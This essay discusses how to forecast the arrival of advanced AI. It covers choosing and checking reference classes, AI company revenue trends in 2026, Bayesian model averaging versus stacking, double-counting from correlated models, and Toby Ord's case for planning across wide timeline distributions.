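David Manheim, an experienced competitive forecaster, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that no event has a single outside view, because a forecaster's model of the world determines which cases look similar to her. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, she could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. She could instead use his family. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might be a better class. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme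 might be better still, but that class has only one member.

Manheim found the same difficulty with AI. He thought the economist Robin Hanson would compare it with other supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, whereas Yudkowsky might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, only faster. Each choice follows from a theory about AI, so people who disagree about the theory will disagree about the class. A case can also stop fitting its class. AI has attracted so much investment since Manheim wrote that it no longer fits the class he attributed to Hanson.

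Manheim recommends consulting many reference classes. His readers pointed out that the hard part is still deciding which classes to take seriously, and one offered $100 to anyone who could solve this. Manheim replied that a useful causal model matters more than a set of weights on the classes. He gave the example of Tesla's share price, which had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. That range was no help when the price stood at $1,800. A forecaster who knows that share prices move roughly at random will take her base rate from the size of past movements instead of from past prices.

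### Checking a reference class

A reader can't prove that a class is the right one, but several faults are easy to look for.

The forecaster should have fixed the membership rule before knowing the outcomes. Freitas-Groff used a class of inventions that had seemed to threaten humanity, and he admits that his definition was subjective. None of them has caused human extinction, so with the prior he used, the estimated rate for n inventions is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Seven inventions give about 6%, and 81 give 0.6%. Counting broad categories of invention therefore gives a much higher rate than counting each invention separately, even though the history is the same. The mathematical conjectures Davidson used are better in this respect because nobody had selected them for difficulty.

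The class should also include cases that failed or remain unfinished. If Kahneman's colleague had considered only the curriculum teams that finished, he would have forecast seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of no textbook. An unfinished case should add its years of effort so far to the total, rather than count as a permanent failure. Suppose four projects succeeded after 20 years each and six others are still going after 50 years. Counting only the successes gives an estimated chance of success of 1 in 20 per year. Dividing the four successes by all 380 years of effort gives 1 in 95.

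The members of a well-chosen class also share the causes that produce the outcome. Kim Jong Un shares an age and a nationality with many North Korean men, but their life expectancy is little help in estimating his risk of being overthrown in a coup. Sometimes the class itself can be used to test the reason for choosing it. If someone compares AGI with well-funded research projects because they think money drives success, then the better-funded projects in the class should have succeeded more often. If they didn't, funding is a poor reason to put AGI in that class.

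A rate can change over time even when the definition of the class stays the same, as METR's doubling time seems to have done. The simplest test is to sort the cases by date and compare the earlier half with the later half. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, an average over the whole period won't describe the past or the future very well.

The forecaster can then test the class by leaving out each case in turn, predicting it from the others and recording how often the actual outcome falls inside her interval. A second test is to imagine making the forecast at an earlier date. Laplace's rule does badly on this second test, as its forecast for the researchers at Dartmouth showed.

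A forecaster should also report how much her answer changes when she uses the best rival classes. Kahneman gave similar advice in the interview quoted by Conversable Economist and credited it to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher. Agreement among the classes is reassuring, but less so if she chose them because they agreed or if they contain many of the same cases.

### AI revenue as a live case

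The AI Futures Project's revenue forecast is a good one to check because its first year is nearly over. It started from about $20 billion in December 2025 and extrapolated growth of 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave the method some weight and said he would treat growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones.

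The $20 billion was roughly the annual revenue of OpenAI, then the leading company. Anthropic has since overtaken it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion a month later. The leading company's revenue therefore grew fourfold in about ten months. The trend line would have given about $65 billion by then.

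OpenAI has grown more slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. That is about two and a half times the forecast's starting point of $20 billion. Mills (2026) had reported nearly $70 billion in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources. The $50 billion figure is more plausible because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

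By Kokotajlo's standard, the leading company's growth implies earlier dates, while OpenAI's growth falls in between. Tracking whichever company leads also exaggerates the trend, because the comparison switches to the faster-growing company each time the lead changes.

The two companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from a Russian technology site, explains that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This hardly affects the forecast, since cutting Anthropic's figure by a third would delay the $100 trillion date by less than four months.

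How quickly growth slows matters far more. Growing 4.1-fold in a year means slightly more than two doublings. The table starts from $81 billion at the end of October 2026, assumes 4.1-fold growth over the first year, and then reduces the number of doublings by a fixed percentage each year:

| Doublings, compared with the year before | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
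| The same | August 2028 | March 2030 | November 2031 |
| 10% fewer | September 2028 | October 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| 20% fewer | October 2028 | December 2031 | Never |
| 30% fewer | December 2028 | Never | Never |

With 20% fewer doublings each year, revenue levels off at about $94 trillion, just short of the target. With 30% fewer, it levels off at about $9 trillion. But all four paths reach $1 trillion within about four months of each other, so revenue over the next two years will provide little evidence about which is right. METR's time horizons had the same problem.

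AI revenue has to level off on all of these paths, because it can't stay larger than the world economy, so the objection that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off doesn't help a forecaster choose between them. On the fastest path, revenue would go from $24 trillion to $100 trillion in the final year. As with Manheim's share prices, the forecaster needs a different base rate, either for how quickly growth slowed in earlier sectors or for how large a part of the economy each sector became.

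The AI Futures Project gives neither figure and doesn't list the sectors it has in mind. Without a list, nobody can check the class for missing failures or for drift. A "fast-growing" sector might be one that doubled every year or one that doubled every decade. A list made from memory would probably leave out industries that faded early, making long periods of growth look more typical than they were.

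The group does mention a general rule of thumb that a trend can be expected to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By December 2025, AI companies had been earning substantial revenue for about three years, so the rule would have extended the trend only to the end of 2028, when revenue would be about $1.4 trillion.

### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, though they don't mean that its effects will be small. They say that turning advances in AI methods into useful products is slower than making the advances, and that organisations take longer still to adopt those products and change how they operate. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. If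 AI follows this pattern, revenue growth should slow long before revenue reaches $100 trillion, even if AI systems keep improving quickly.

Critics reply that AI may lack the feature that slowed the earlier technologies. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the work of fitting itself into a business. AI companies can also use their systems for their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

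The AI Futures Project treats AI as a possible exception because AI could in principle do everything. This is a weak basis for forecasting AGI, because AI that can do everything is AGI. Someone who extends the revenue trend to $100 trillion for that reason has assumed that AGI will arrive in time to keep the trend going.

The normal-technology class is most convincing for AI systems that still need people to reorganise work around them. It is therefore much better evidence of how quickly such systems will spread than of when researchers will build one that doesn't need this reorganisation. Slow adoption could hold revenue down for years after AI had become capable enough to count as AGI. The group acknowledges that it isn't clear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

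Adoption so far looks faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. According to Financial Express, the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. But a business can buy a service long before it reorganises its work around that service. Anthropic built its lead among businesses on programming tools, which software developers can start using without changing much else.

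There are also signs that growth is slowing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. The third-quarter rate still amounts to about 4.6-fold growth in a year, so the slowdown has only brought Anthropic back towards the trend. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing of a sharp slowdown to come, though companies selling shares routinely warn investors about such risks. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, and its customers might buy less if they had to pay enough to cover its costs.

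The two views make different predictions about where the money will come from. Software budgets can't cover many more ninefold increases in customers' spending, so keeping up that pace would require money that now pays wages. AI will look like a member of the older class if spending on it levels off at a size typical of business software, but the older sectors will be a poor guide if that spending starts to replace a large share of companies' payrolls. Total revenue should begin to help distinguish the two views from late 2027. Over the following year, it would grow 4.1-fold on the fastest path in the table and 2.7-fold on the slowest.

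## Combining models and reference classes when none is known to be right

A forecaster who needs a date now can't wait until late 2027 to see which reference class AI revenue belongs to. She has several models and reference classes that give different forecasts, and she can't prove that any of them is right. One option is to take a weighted average of the forecasts, but choosing the weights is hard.

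### How evidence changes the weights

The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. For an event X, such as AGI arriving by 2036, and candidate models M₁, M₂ and so on, the formula is:

P(X | data) = Σ P(X | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

Each model's forecast counts in proportion to its weight, P(Mₖ | data), which is the probability that the model is the right one given the data. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

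P(Mₖ | data) ∝ P(Mₖ) × P(data | Mₖ)

P(Mₖ) is the weight the forecaster gave model Mₖ beforehand, and P(data | Mₖ) is the probability under that model of what then happened. She multiplies the two for each model and scales the products so that they add up to one.

Davidson offers an example in which the data change the weights enormously. Someone in 1956 gives 20% to the view that AGI is impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure are certain. Under Laplace's rule, their probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 64/65, or 1/65. The weight on "impossible" in 2020 is therefore:

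0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/65) ≈ 94%

Davidson gave this figure as 92%, but the conclusion is the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the probability of 64 failures is 99/163, or 61%, and the weight on "impossible" rises only to 29%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points:

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, both views combined |
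|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 3.2% |

Laplace's rule is the most optimistic, yet it produces the lowest forecast because it fit the past so poorly that almost all the weight moved to the only alternative, that AGI is impossible. The 94% weight on "impossible" reflects that poor fit more than any evidence that AGI is impossible. If the forecaster had split the 80% equally between Laplace's rule and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on "impossible" would have reached only 37%.

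The same 64 years do little to separate the more cautious rules. Starting from equal weights, they shift the balance between 1/10 and 1/100 to 17% and 83%, but between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 only to 49% and 51%. Both of the latter rules gave failure a high probability, and data can settle the weights only between models that assign the data different probabilities.

### When the models agree about the past

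In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four of the trends forecasters fit to METR's time horizons match the data about equally well, so the data will barely change the weights a forecaster gives them.

The next table shows how much those weights matter. The second column is the approximate chance that the 50% horizon reaches 125 years by mid-2031, treating each of Moss's intervals as a bell curve. The other columns show three sets of weights that a reasonable person might choose:

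| Trend | 125 years by mid-2031 | Equal weights | Mostly exponential | Mostly accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Power law | 84% | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| Quadratic | 95% | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| Saturating | About 0% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| **Combined forecast** | | **46%** | **20%** | **81%** |

All three forecasters have the same data and fitted curves. Averaging shows where they disagree about the shape of the trend, but it doesn't remove the disagreement.

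The weights can also depend on how wide a prior the analyst gives a parameter. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. An analyst who knows little about it might use a normal prior with a scale of 10, or one with a scale of 100. Both are nearly flat between −1 and 1, so the fitted model hardly changes. But the wider prior spreads its probability over many more values that turn out to be wrong, which cuts the model's weight by a factor of about ten. A forecaster who uses a wide prior for how strongly a trend might accelerate can therefore penalise the accelerating model heavily without meaning to.

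### Why a better score is not a statement of odds

Analysts often compare models by predictive score instead. They leave out each data point in turn, take the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and add up the results. Because the scores are logarithms, a difference between them can be converted into odds, but those odds may be unreliable. Moss's scores differed by at most about six points, which would make the best trend about 400 (e⁶) times as probable as the worst. When Moss added METR's older measurements, the largest difference fell to about three points, or odds of 20 to 1.

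Neither figure gives sensible odds, because the scores are estimates from a limited sample. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) compares two models of radon levels and finds a difference of 10.2 points, with a standard error of 5.1. Converting 10.2 directly gives odds of about 27,000 to 1, but the difference is only two standard errors from zero, so the models might predict equally well.

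Yao and colleagues deal with this by randomly reweighting the data points many times, calculating the models' weights each time, and averaging the results. If the uncertainty in the radon comparison is roughly bell-shaped, this averaging gives the better model about 97% of the weight, or odds of around 30 to 1.

Even the standard error can be unreliable, according to *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020), when the models make similar predictions, when there are few observations, or when outliers show that the models are misspecified. The first two conditions apply to time horizons. The rival trends are nearly identical over the years with data, and although METR has recorded many task attempts, they come from far fewer AI models, which limits the evidence about the trend. The scores also measure how well each trend predicts omitted results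 from those same years, whereas the forecaster wants to know about 2031.

### If the right model is not on the list

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the true model isn't among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Anyone forecasting AI is surely in the M-open case.

Yao and colleagues give a simple example in which an analyst with enough data becomes certain of a wrong model. The data come from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4, and the analyst has eight candidate models, with whole-number means from 1 to 8. All eight have the correct spread but the wrong mean. The closest is 3, followed by 4. On average, each observation adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 3 over 4. The odds are typically about 150 to 1 after 50 observations and about 500 million to 1 after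 200.

Their alternative, called stacking, drops the question of which model is true. It looks for the weights that would have made the combined forecast as accurate as possible on data left out of the fit:

choose w₁, w₂, … to maximise Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ) )

Here yᵢ is the data point left out, and the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. In the example, stacking eventually puts about 60% of the weight on the mean of 3 and 40% on the mean of 4. The resulting mixture is slightly too wide but centred in about the right place, and more data don't push it towards a single wrong answer.

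Stacking chooses weights that make the combined model predict well, so a model's weight is not the probability that the model is true. Korenblit gave 64% of the weight to a trend that bends in early 2024, but that doesn't mean there is a 64% chance the trend bent.

Stacking needs outcomes to learn from, which limits its use for AI timelines. The weights that best predict time horizons up to 2025 may work poorly for 2035, especially if the models differ mainly in how they treat AI research done by AI. Yao and colleagues also found that the weights can be unstable in small samples, and that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. A forecaster can't stack Davidson's reference classes at all, because AGI hasn't arrived yet and there are no outcomes to score them against.

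### Models that share data and assumptions

Stacking also handles near-copies in the list better than Bayesian averaging does. In the bell-curve example, after 15 observations, the model with a mean of 3 typically outweighs the model with a mean of 4 by about 4.5 to 1. If the analyst adds four more copies of the model with a mean of 4 and gives every entry the same starting weight, the five copies together outweigh the better model by about 5 to 4.5, although she has learned nothing new. When Yao and colleagues added copies like this, the predictions from Bayesian averaging got worse and those from stacking stayed the same.

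Someone combining timelines models can unintentionally count the same evidence more than once. METR's trend line, both AI Futures Project models and all four of Moss's curves are fitted to measurements of time horizons on METR's tasks. If those tasks are a poor guide to real work, all of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as this many independent ones:

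n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2. Models built by different teams can still be highly correlated, as with the ten oil-price models of 1980, which all used the same assumptions about supply and demand.

Climate scientists have studied the problem closely because research centres borrow code and ideas from one another. Reto Knutti and his colleagues found that climate models fall into families whose members produce similar results, so a collection of several dozen models provides far fewer independent estimates. They proposed a weighting scheme that gives a model more weight for matching observations and less for resembling other models. Two identical models would split the weight that one would have received alone.

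This is harder to apply to AI forecasts. Climate modellers can compare their models' output with detailed regional records of temperature and rainfall, but timelines models produce a handful of dates, and two models can give the same date for entirely different reasons. For timelines models, it is more useful to list each model's inputs and see which ones recur.

### Counting the same trend twice

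The same evidence can also enter a forecast twice, once through a model and again through a reference class. Suppose a forecaster starts with Davidson's rule, which gives a 5% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 when it counts research effort. She raises this to 50% because of the growth in time horizons. Then she reads the AI Futures Project's forecast, treats it as new evidence of the same strength, and reaches 95%. But that forecast relies heavily on the same growth, so she has counted it twice.

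Davidson's estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts research effort instead of calendar years, because AI research has been growing unusually fast. He warns that the 4% already includes some of this effect if a forecaster chose her first-trial probability by looking at other fields where research grew just as fast, or with AI's rapid growth in mind. Davidson tried to avoid this himself, and suggests that anyone who didn't should give more weight to the calendar-year version.

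Revenue growth could now be double-counted in the same way. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate revenue separately, but since August 2026 it has been one of the anchors in the group's model. Anyone who still adjusts the model's date because revenue is growing quickly is counting that growth twice.

### The models nobody has listed

None of these methods gives any weight to a model that nobody has thought of. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, gives the example of financial risk models before 2008. They didn't produce a wide range for the chance that mortgages in different regions would fail together, because they didn't include that possibility. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the paper's prose under his direction.)

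Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a simple way to leave room for such errors in 2010. They were concerned with estimates of very unlikely disasters. If a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is probably much larger than that. Let A be the claim that the argument behind a forecast is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

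An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the last term is not zero. The forecaster has to state what she would believe without the argument.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 and only a 1% chance that it comes after 2060 or never. If the model turned out to be unsound, the forecaster would fall back on 20% and 30%. Her overall forecast depends on how far she trusts the model:

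| Chance that the model is sound | By 2030 | After 2060 or never |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 1% |
| 90% | 56% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 48% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 15.5% |

Allowing a 30% chance that the model is unsound lowers the probability of an early arrival by only a fifth, but raises the probability of a very late one almost tenfold. Nearly all of that late probability comes from the case where the model is unsound, so refining the model's own 1% estimate for a very late arrival would be a waste of effort.

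Fauriat would object, correctly, that the fallback figures depend on another set of assumptions, which might also be wrong. The formula still requires the forecaster to write the fallback down. A reference class like Davidson's is a reasonable source for it, provided the class doesn't rely on the same evidence as the model.

The probability that the model is sound is also a judgment, though past models provide a little evidence. The AI Futures Project later found structural mistakes in both its April 2025 and December 2025 models. Two cases are a tiny reference class, but they suggest that a model is unlikely to be completely sound, so it makes more sense to estimate how likely it is to be wrong by enough to matter. The mistakes in the April model shifted its dates by years, while correcting those in the December model changed the dates much less.

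### Adjusting a model by hand

Forecasters usually make this kind of correction informally. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the AI Futures Project's new model with their own parameters, then adjusted the results to get what they call their "all-things-considered" views.

Lifland's adjustment moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and lengthened the late tail. He adjusted less for unknown mistakes than he had with the AI 2027 model because the new model was better tested and less likely to contain simple bugs.

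Kokotajlo kept his median unchanged and widened the distribution on both sides, with about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He still gave some weight to his intuition that the automated coder was close, because an earlier scenario of his, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had relied almost entirely on intuition and had held up well. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, and he thought AI systems might still be far from human level at learning on the job and from little data.

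These adjustments are difficult to check. Lifland thinks his adjustment to the AI 2027 model has held up, but no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was judging it by a later forecast. The December adjustment did badly by the same test. In April 2026, new data led him to move his median for the automated coder to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's unadjusted result.

Some evidence supports the direction Lifland chose. The structural errors the group has found in its own models have mostly made dates too early, as when it left out diminishing returns or the time needed to train a new model. Model builders can easily overlook obstacles, which makes their forecasts too early. But Cotra's biological anchors model gave dates that were too late, because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Lifland's rule may suit models in which AI speeds up its own development but work poorly for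 models that leave this out.

Waiting for the predicted dates to pass won't settle much either. If 2026 ends without the dramatic change to which Kokotajlo gave 9%, someone who gave it 3% will have done better, but only by 97 to 91, which is almost no evidence. A useful test would need many short-term questions for which the forecaster recorded the model's raw answer, the adjusted answer and the reason for the difference. Fifty or so results would be enough to see whether the adjustments had helped. Lifland did publish a list of the adjustments he considered, which is a start, but outsiders can't examine the part of Kokotajlo's view that depends on private information.

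### Planning with a wide distribution

Combining several models, reference classes and an allowance for error usually produces a very wide range of dates. Ord argued in 2026 that people should accept this range and plan for it instead of joining the "short" or "long" timelines camp. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away. He uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology.

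Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, and none of them has good grounds for confidence that the others are wrong. Forecasters known for early dates also have wide distributions. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides that forecast into 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability.

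Ord suggests that it would be reasonable for a reader to average the published distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects later dates. The warning about shared assumptions applies here too, because forecasters read one another's work and adjust to it, so the three forecasts are not independent. One of Ord's critics says he usually reports something close to the view he would hold without deferring to others, so that people don't end up deferring to each other in a circle.

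A wide distribution is still useful for decisions. Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The book is still a better choice than a quicker project if it would otherwise have been worth at least 1.25 times as much. If the chance were 50%, it would have to be worth twice as much. Ord concludes that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He also thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

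The main objection is that other things matter besides probability. The same critic puts about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He accepts much of Ord's argument but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He argues that fewer people are prepared for it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like the present one. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

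They disagree about both when AI will arrive and how much more good is done by work aimed at an early arrival. Suppose the chance of arrival within five years is 20%, as Ord believes, and that work aimed at an early arrival does four times as much good if AI comes early as work aimed at a later arrival does if it comes late. The two kinds of work then have equal expected value, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If the chance is 50%, the work aimed at an early arrival has four times the expected value. Ord agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so they differ over the size of this multiplier, and better timelines models would help only with the dates.

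Another reader objected that Ord's milestone is too vague, because people could argue for years about whether an AI system was capable of taking over. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, also has drawbacks. Forecasters can end up arguing about the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matters to anyone's plans, and they still have to estimate how the milestone's date relates to the deadline for their work.
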